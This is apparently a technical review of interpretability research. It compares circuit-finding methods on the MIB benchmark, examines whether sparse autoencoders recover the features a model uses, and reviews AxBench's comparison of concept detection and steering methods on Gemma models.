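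Learned-mask methods search for the whole circuit at once. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely it is to belong to the circuit. At each training step, the method keeps some edges, ablates others and partly ablates the rest, then adjusts all the numbers by gradient descent. The loss penalises changes in the model's predictions and large circuits. Because the method ablates many edges together, it can in principle detect that two edges are redundant. The mask method that Mueller and colleagues tested, uniform gradient sampling, ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU for their larger models, even with one example at a time.

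### MIB's comparison of circuits

Accurate estimates of each component's effect do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Zhang and Wang found that GIM, a method designed to find faithful circuits, estimated the effects of individual heads significantly less accurately than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. Researchers have to test the circuits themselves to learn which method finds the best ones.

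The circuit track of MIB does this for four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each method ranks the model's edges. The benchmark then builds circuits from the ranking and replaces activations outside each circuit with counterfactual ones. The first four columns below give the circuit-model distance (CMD) on the indirect-object task, where 0 is best. The last column gives the AUROC for ranking the edges of a small model with a known circuit, where higher is better. A dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

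| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
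| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG on inputs was the best method on average, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little because CMD weights very large circuits so heavily. EAP-IG's extra passes don't always help. On the harder science questions with Llama, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.18 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 for EAP-IG on inputs and 0.37 for EAP-IG on activations.

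The choice of replacement activations made a larger difference than most refinements. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 when it ranked edges using counterfactual activations, which was better than the 0.29 it scored using average activations. The benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual activations, so a method that searches with them has an advantage. Methods that ranked individual neurons also did poorly, probably because including a neuron adds all of its outgoing connections to the circuit's size.

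Information flow routes is the only non-causal method in the table. It ranks an edge highly if the earlier component's output is close to the later component's input. It uses no counterfactual prompt and doesn't estimate the edge's effect on the answer. On Gemma and Llama, its circuits for the indirect-object task were worse than random ones. It did better on arithmetic with Llama, where it scored 0.22 against 0.75 for random circuits (lower is better), but EAP did better still, at 0.01. The similarity between two vectors evidently carries some information about a circuit, but it can't replace an estimate of the effect.

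### Why the exact method can lose

Exact patching scores best on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen it scores far below the method that approximates it. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it scores each edge independently, so the scores may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

An OR gate shows the second problem. Let m = A + B − AB, where A and B are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching either one alone has no effect, so exact patching ranks both at the bottom, even though a circuit that leaves out both fails completely. Plain attribution patching also gives each an effect of zero, because the slope with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 on the original prompt, and the same holds for B by symmetry. EAP-IG on inputs detects the redundant pair that exact patching misses, provided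 A and B fall from 1 to 0 together as the input gradually changes. The slope then rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so each component gets an effect of −0.5.

Scoring edges independently cannot fully explain the result for Qwen, because plain EAP does the same and still did better than exact patching, scoring 0.15 against 0.49. EAP estimates the quantity that exact patching measures, so it should not do much better on the same prompts. The smaller number of examples used for exact patching is a more likely cause, especially as edge effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. Mueller and colleagues did not test this by giving both methods the same examples. The learned mask, which does evaluate edges together, was not the best method overall either. On the multiple-choice task with Qwen, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.05 for EAP-IG on activations.

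The known-circuit result is harder to explain, because exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 means that it usually ranked the true edges below the others, in a model with only six layers and four heads per layer. Random rankings scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests the test is noisy. With only one such model, the test is weak evidence both against exact patching and for the methods that scored well.

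The ranking changes somewhat with the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer more than the full model does. Exact patching has the best CPR on GPT-2 small, at 2.30 against 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs, but again falls behind on Qwen, at 1.21 against 1.63. The learned mask scored 0.97 and 0.98 on the two models. Scores near 1 are expected from a method that trains circuits to match the model and doesn't reward them for exceeding it.

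### Ensembles and filters

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition. One team combined existing methods by averaging the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and by using EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a learned mask. Averaging all four raised CPR on the indirect-object task to 2.43 on GPT-2 small and 1.88 on Qwen, but barely changed CMD, which was already close to 0.

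A second team noticed that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others. They resampled the training data many times and removed edges whose sign was unstable. They also fixed the proportion of edges with positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy construction of the circuit with an optimisation over all edges. With Llama, the full procedure raised CPR on the indirect-object task from 2.08 to 2.39, but its CMD on the multiple-choice task was 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 to 0.16 scored by the versions of EAP and EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that removing unstable edges acts as regularisation, which discourages circuits from fitting accidents of the training sample.

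The third team scored complete paths from the input to the output. Their method showed the same pattern as exact patching, with a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen. Good results on GPT-2 small, the most studied model in the field, may therefore not carry over to other models.

Small gains in this competition call for some caution. Arad and colleagues say all their scores come from MIB's private test set, but their scores for the existing methods match MIB's main results, not its separate private-test results. Using exact patching's private-set CPR of 2.39 for GPT-2 small reduces the best ensemble's lead to 0.04.

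### SHAP and the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents also requires estimates that take little compute. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested SHAP, a widely used way of explaining predictions. SHAP credits each input with its contribution to a prediction, averaged over the different orders of adding the inputs. For a linear probe, this is the input's weight times the difference between its value and its average value.

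Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using the latents of an SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They used SHAP to score how much each latent contributed to the probes' predictions. To measure causal effects, they increased 116 latents one at a time at the last token and recorded how GPT-2's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

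SHAP predicted these effects poorly. The rank correlation between the sizes of a latent's SHAP score and its effect was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the MLP. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's weights predicted direction better (0.41), but not size (0.10). On the MLP probe, agreement among SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them has identified the causes.

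The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew which words had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the latents whose activations had changed with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many latents, each too small to detect.

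The main weakness of the study is that it used SHAP to explain the probes but tested those explanations by intervening on GPT-2. A probe can rely on latents that GPT-2 ignores, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test. The results are a good reason not to treat an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the model, but they don't show how well attribution works when researchers apply it to the model's own output. Some evidence suggests that it works better there. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to estimate the effects of SAE latents on the choice between singular and plural verbs. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation to find.

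## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features a model uses?

A circuit made of SAE latents explains a model only if the latents correspond to something in the model. The usual argument for this correspondence is that if a model builds each activation from a few of its own features, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few latents should find those features. Nobody can check this directly in a real language model, but researchers have tested three predictions that follow from it. A good dictionary should leave little of the activation out, each latent should be active whenever its feature is present, and two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same latents. SAEs fall short on all three, by an amount that depends on the model and the SAE design.

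### What the reconstruction leaves out

Reconstructions are never exact, and explained variance can hide how much is missing. In many models, a few tokens have massive activations, with values so large that most of the variance in the residual stream lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained share of the variance into two parts:

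U_total = w₁ · U_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · U_rest,

where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, w₁ is about 0.999. Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly but missed 33% of the remaining variance. The total unexplained share was still only about 0.0011 × 0.33, or 0.0004, so the SAEs scored 99.96%.

The effect varies across published dictionaries. In Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 is typically about 99 times the unexplained share of total variance. The typical ratio is 2.1 in Google's Gemma Scope 2 and close to 1 in three other collections. Much of this comes from preprocessing. When Delisle and Tan dropped the 0.8% of activations with the most extreme sizes, Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03. Their own SAEs, with 64 active latents, still missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside PC1.

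### Why a latent can miss its feature

The sparsity penalty can keep a latent inactive when it should be active. Suppose an SAE has one latent for landmarks in Paris and another for the Eiffel Tower, whose directions p and e are orthogonal unit vectors. If the activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt is p + e, the SAE can reconstruct it with both latents at a value of 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But if training changes the Eiffel Tower latent's direction to (p + e)/√2, that latent can reconstruct the activation at a value of √2 with the Paris latent inactive, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ.

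The change lowers the loss because the reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser. The "landmarks in Paris" latent is now inactive on the Eiffel Tower. A researcher who ablated it there would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate feature absorption with a latent for words that start with S. It might be active on 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%, because latents for particular words, such as "short", have absorbed the feature there. To measure absorption, they train a probe for each first letter and calculate how much of the probe's direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. This measure assumes that the probe's weights give the feature's true direction, but Haufe and colleagues' argument about filters and patterns gives reason to doubt that.

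An SAE may also have a low absorption score because many of its latents are never active. Karvonen and colleagues first reported that ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than other designs, but after they improved the training, ReLU SAEs showed the most. They now think inactive latents caused the original result.

Latents can also become inactive when only the wording of a text changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents for each activation. They measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare latents in GPT-2, the average rate fell from 0.645 with k = 32 to 0.497 with k = 128, while dictionary size made little difference.

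Many rare latents are barely in the top k, so a small shift can push them out. Latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. Some of these latents may respond to the wording itself, in which case they should drop out when it changes. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have favored a larger k and made rare latents less reliable.

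### Dictionary size

A larger dictionary may replace one general latent with several specific ones, which is known as feature splitting. An SAE with 4,000 latents might have one for landmarks in Paris, while an SAE with 65,000 might have separate latents for the city's towers, museums and churches. It is unclear which of these latents, if any, is a unit the model itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites work by Leask and colleagues in which a second SAE, trained on the latents of the first, broke them down further, so even a very specific latent may not be a basic unit.

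When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and interpretability scores generally improved, but absorption got worse except in the Matryoshka SAE, where it barely changed. This design trains nested dictionaries together, so a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which tends to keep the latents in that group general.

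More recent results suggest that splitting is less of a problem than it first appeared. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in their 4,000-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. Some general latents disappeared in larger dictionaries but returned in still larger ones, alongside the specific latents. But Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, so it is unclear how far these results apply to models that generate text.

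### Random seeds and training data

Splitting could simply mean that SAEs of different sizes describe the same features at different levels of detail, but this cannot explain differences between SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

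Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their 32,768 latents in Pythia 160M and 30% of their 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia SAE had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict well when the latent would be active (a score of 0.865 out of 1), yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some features that are easy to interpret, and another run may not find the same latent even when its meaning is clear. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a list of the features the model uses.

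Pairs of ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty shared more latents than pairs of TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 found that over 90% were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it.

Delisle and Tan found that, in most of the models they tested, the latents that mattered most to the model were less reproducible than other latents. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

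They traced this to PC1. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal direction and the activation is (6, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and value 6 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 5, also reconstruct it exactly, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK training doesn't favour either solution, so different runs can learn different latents. If a researcher then deletes the first latent of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (3, −4), with a large vertical part that the activation doesn't have. The model's predictions get worse, and the latent looks important even though it may not correspond to any feature.

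A penalty on the latents' values favours the single latent, since 6 is less than 5 + 5. Adding it in GPT-2 raised the proportion of the top 50 latents shared between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards raised the proportion to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But runs still shared only 44% to 68% of their latents across the whole dictionary, so PC1 explains why the top-ranked latents were unstable but not why so many others are.

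The correction also made the ranking better reflect which latents the model uses. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and patched them to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After they excluded latents aligned with PC1, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. These rates are still low. In Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is less dominant, patching worked about 64% of the time with or without the correction.

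The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. BatchTopK, one of the two designs in the table, is a version of TopK that applies the limit across a whole batch of activations.

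| Training activations | BatchTopK latents shared with reference | ReLU latents shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction barely changed over the same range. In one ReLU dictionary, loss recovered was 0.993 after 5 million training activations and 0.995 after 500 million. Most other benchmark scores showed no clear trend. Someone who watched only the benchmarks could end training long before the latents stopped changing.

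Independent runs would probably overlap even less than this. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights.

### Recovering features known in advance

If SAEs disagree, they cannot all have found the one true set of features, but their disagreement doesn't show how close any of them came. Synthetic data can show this because the true features are known. In the simplest synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, all 3,200 features were equally frequent, and three of the four SAE designs failed. One of these, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the true directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that they were recoverable from the data.

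The researchers then made the features' frequencies more realistic, ranging from about 1 in 16 activations to about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features those three recovered were among the most frequent.

The two kinds of score differ because some features are active far more often than others. In this data, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all the times a feature is active, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the data while missing most of the features. This matters little when summarising typical activations, but a great deal when looking for rare and unexpected behaviour.

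The features in this synthetic setting are independent of one another and point in random directions. Real features are unlikely to have either property, which Korznikov and colleagues think would only make recovery harder. TopK's success may also be specific to the synthetic setting, because it had no comparable advantage in their tests on real activations.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to test whether the usual scores could distinguish a fully trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three partly random versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second kept its encoder weights fixed at random values. In the third, called "soft-frozen", training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of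 at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

They used three tests besides reconstruction:

- **Interpretability:** how accurately a language model predicts which passages activate a latent, given a description of it.
- **Sparse probing:** how accurately a single well-chosen latent identifies a concept, such as a text's language.
- **Causal editing:** whether patching latents from "Tokyo" into "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. The score averages the rate of successful changes and the rate at which other facts stay the same.

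The partly random SAEs scored nearly the same as the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures use whichever partly random SAE did best on each test. The separate results for BatchTopK are less even.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
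| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Some of the scores look better than they are. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing, and an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on causal editing because it fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others. The random decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. At layer 19, every SAE scored close to 0.5 on causal editing, including the trained ones, so the tie there doesn't show whether training helps.

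These SAEs are also only partly random. When the decoder is random, training can still adjust the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when each latent is active, which is all that interpretability and sparse probing depend on. Training can also change a soft-frozen decoder considerably. If a latent starts at a random direction r, training can move it to 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is any feature direction at right angles to r. Its similarity to f is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but it can still move a long way towards one.

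The random encoder is the most informative comparison, because training can change only each latent's activation threshold. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by chance, and sparse probing selects the best match.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right for the tests on real activations. If a partly random SAE can score 0.87 on interpretability, a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has failed. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The results on synthetic data, however, do count against the SAE designs.

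### Which benchmarks can be trusted?

Chanin checked whether each SAEBench measure behaves as a measure of quality should. For example, scores should rise as an SAE trains, but two scores fell during training when the tests deleted 500 latents. One was Spurious Correlation Removal, which ranked a perfect dictionary below many trained SAEs. The other was Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether deleting the latents linked to one category, such as a profession, harms only the probe for that category.

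Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four versions. On several of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. Researchers usually compare SAEs that are about this similar, so some reported improvements are probably due to chance.

Four of the seven scores that worked measure reconstruction, which can be high even when an SAE has missed most of the features. Of the other three, one comes from the causal editing test and two from sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable measure in the audit. Two single-run scores on it need to differ by 0.004 to be distinguishable when the probe uses one latent, compared with 0.035 on the original sparse probing test.

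Korznikov and colleagues used the original test, on which the trained SAE led the random decoder by only about 0.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. A more precise test might have separated the two.

On synthetic data, sparse probing tended to give higher scores to SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for most settings. But it is poor at distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

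The audit also weakens some earlier conclusions about SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight measures, but two of those five were Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation. The audit did not cover absorption, where Matryoshka SAEs had a clear lead.

### Comparisons that favour SAEs

An SAE could find interpretable latents that reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on two versions of Pythia 1B, one fully trained and one with its initial random weights. The SAEs for the trained model scored much higher on most measures, especially sparse probing, but only slightly higher on interpretability. That small difference is another sign that the interpretability score is a weak test.

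Some of the difference comes from the models. Ordinary probes on the residual stream were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so the trained model's SAE had more information to work with. But the random model's SAEs did about as well as or worse than probes that read raw values from its residual stream, so they added little. This is reasonable evidence that SAEs pick up structure the model has learned, though not that each latent matches one of the model's features.

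*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also compared SAE latents with neurons in Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, measuring how differently each unit responds to different concepts. The latents separated concepts better than the models' own neurons did, and partly suppressing latents gave more precise control over a concept than partly suppressing neurons. Neurons are an easy baseline because many are polysemantic, and a comparison with partly random SAEs would be more demanding.

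### Can SAEs be made identifiable?

A method is identifiable if enough data leads it to a single answer. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and latent values, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

Two SAEs can learn the same dictionary and still disagree about which features are present in an activation. Suppose both have the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and can use two latents at a time. The activation (0.6, 1.8) equals 0.6a + 1.8b and also b + c. Both decompositions are exact and use two latents, so one SAE could activate the latents for a and b while the other activates those for b and c. Some studies compare only decoder directions, which would miss this disagreement.

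The problem arises because b and c point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Mathematicians who study sparse codes rule this out with the restricted isometry property,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D is the dictionary, z is any sparse set of latent values and δ is small. Roughly, any small group of directions must be almost at right angles to one another. Nobody can check every group in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. If reconstruction is also good and the latents occur in varied enough combinations, they prove that the latent values are nearly unique.

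Their improved SAEs also allow negative latent values. Ordinary SAEs often need two latents with opposite directions to represent one axis, which wastes space and violates the condition above. The improved SAEs were more stable than standard TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction error.

Other theoretical work studies when the problem has a unique solution. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set, that the features occur in all combinations, and that their directions are distinct enough. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features at a time. Any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features at a time for some inputs.

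They give the example of someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the pair. This saves a word until the person sees a tree alone and has to say something like "tree-and-pavement without the pavement". Separate words are more efficient in the long run. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) makes the related argument that, if the world consists of sparse and distinct concepts, the best solution under certain constraints gives each concept its own neuron. With too few neurons, the concepts are spread across them in a way that a sparse method can undo.

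Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for all the features should recover the most common ones, which fits the finding that frequent latents are more likely to recur across random seeds. But the theorem applies only to dictionaries whose error is close to the lowest possible, and training may not produce one. On Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, three of the four dictionary designs missed more than 90% of the features, even though the dictionaries had room for all of them.

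Identifiability would make SAE results repeatable, which Nelson and colleagues rightly call a minimum requirement, but it would not make them correct. Absorption lowers the training loss, so independent runs could all learn the same "landmarks in Paris" latent that does not activate on the Eiffel Tower.

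## Which method detects and steers a known concept best?

An SAE that misses many of a model's features might still be useful to someone who already knows which concept she wants to detect or steer. Detection could mean finding every text that mentions the Eiffel Tower, and steering could mean making the model bring the Eiffel Tower into answers about other subjects. Researchers can score both tasks without knowing the model's true features. In the broadest comparisons so far, directions learned from labelled examples detect concepts better than SAE latents do, and prompting steers the model better than changing its activations does.

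### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on both tasks. It used the residual stream at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts are descriptions of SAE latents, written by language models for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents.

Each concept comes with 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each answer. The negative examples are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions. The test set has about 72 examples per concept and adds hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. If the concept were river banks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

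Most of the methods learn a single direction w for each concept. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. The linear probe is a standard logistic classifier. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, trains one direction for both detection and steering. During training it adds w to the activations in proportion to how strongly they already point along w, and adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the positive examples. With an SAE latent, detection uses the encoder weights and steering uses the decoder direction. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices, is a baseline for steering.

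| Method | Detection (mean AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

### What the detection scores measure

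The differences among the top three detection scores are not statistically significant. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and does not use the model's activations, scores within 0.03 of the best method. Most of the test can therefore be passed by recognising words, so a probe's score of 0.940 is weak evidence that it detects more in the activations than which words the text contains.

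A classifier could also do fairly well just by telling the two models' text apart, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which makes this shortcut less effective, but they appear only in the test set. Wu and colleagues say that the bag-of-words classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models.

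The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries and differ only in which latent represents the concept. The latent whose description supplied the concept scores 0.695, while the latent that best separated the 144 training examples scores 0.917. The dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but the automatic descriptions did not identify it. Some of the improvement may come from the same shortcuts, because among thousands of latents a few will happen to track a writer's habits. Someone who needs 144 labelled examples to find the right latent could instead use them to compute a difference-in-means direction, which detects slightly better and needs no dictionary.

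Concepts are rarer in practice than in a balanced test, so Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, leaving only about 1% of the examples positive. The ranking of the methods barely changed.

### What the steering scores measure

To steer, the researchers add αw to the activations while the model answers an instruction, where α sets the strength. A language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

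score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. They try 14 strengths for each concept on five instructions and test the best one on five others.

Two examples from Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate the same scoring rule. With a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1 for fluency and 2 each for concept and instruction, so its overall score was the harmonic mean, 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, Gemma answered a question about visiting Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This answer scored 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

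The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the SAE-steered answers scored above zero. For the probe, at most 9.8% did. Most answers steered by these methods score zero, and a difference such as 0.165 against 0.157 reflects a small number of successes.

Prompting gained the most from the larger model, scoring about 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B. In this method, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. ReFT-r1 scored nearly as high as prompting at layer 10 of the small model (0.633 against 0.698), but it did not improve on the large one, where it scored 0.630 and 0.401 at the two layers. These results are only weak evidence about the effect of scale because they come from two models in one family.

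Supervised methods need new examples for each concept. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues trained a generator to turn a concept's description into a ReFT-r1 direction, then tested it on descriptions it had not seen. At layer 20, the steering score fell from 0.509 with ordinary ReFT-r1 to 0.415 with generated directions in Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.630 to 0.466 in Gemma 2 9B. The lower scores are still more than twice the SAE's at that layer (0.151 and 0.191), but training the generator required ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 other concepts.

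### Why a probe detects well and steers badly

The probe and difference-in-means learn from the same examples and detect the concept equally well, but difference-in-means steers more than twice as well. This is probably because a probe's weights are what Haufe and colleagues call a filter, which extracts the concept from the activations, while the difference in means is a pattern, which shows how the activations change with the concept.

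In their example, the activation is (c + d, d), where c represents the city and d something unrelated. The probe's weights, (1, −1), cancel d to read c. Adding those weights to the activation has the same effect as raising c by 2 and lowering d by 1, so later layers receive an unrelated change along with the intended one. Adding the difference in means changes only c, provided d has the same average in both classes. In a real model, a probe's weights may cancel many unrelated signals, and steering more strongly with them increases all the side effects. Wu and colleagues found that, for every method, stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less well.

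A direction that detects a concept well can still steer poorly. Difference-in-means scored 0.239 on steering and ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, although both use one direction and the same data. A model can represent a concept along a direction that its later layers hardly use. ReFT-r1's training takes the model's output into account, which favours directions that affect what the model writes. But a vector trained on the output alone, to make the positive examples more likely, scored 0.026 on steering, the worst of all the methods, even though it detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.912. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning to detect and steer together may help.

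Similarly, choosing SAE latents with the training labels raised the detection score by 0.222 but slightly lowered the steering score.

### Do SAE latents make better probes?

A few latents together may detect a concept well even when a single latent detects it poorly. Such a combination may also beat an ordinary probe when training examples are scarce or some are mislabeled. If a dictionary already has latents for roughly the right concepts, a classifier only has to choose among them. That should take fewer examples than finding a new direction in thousands of dimensions, and wrong labels should mislead the classifier less.

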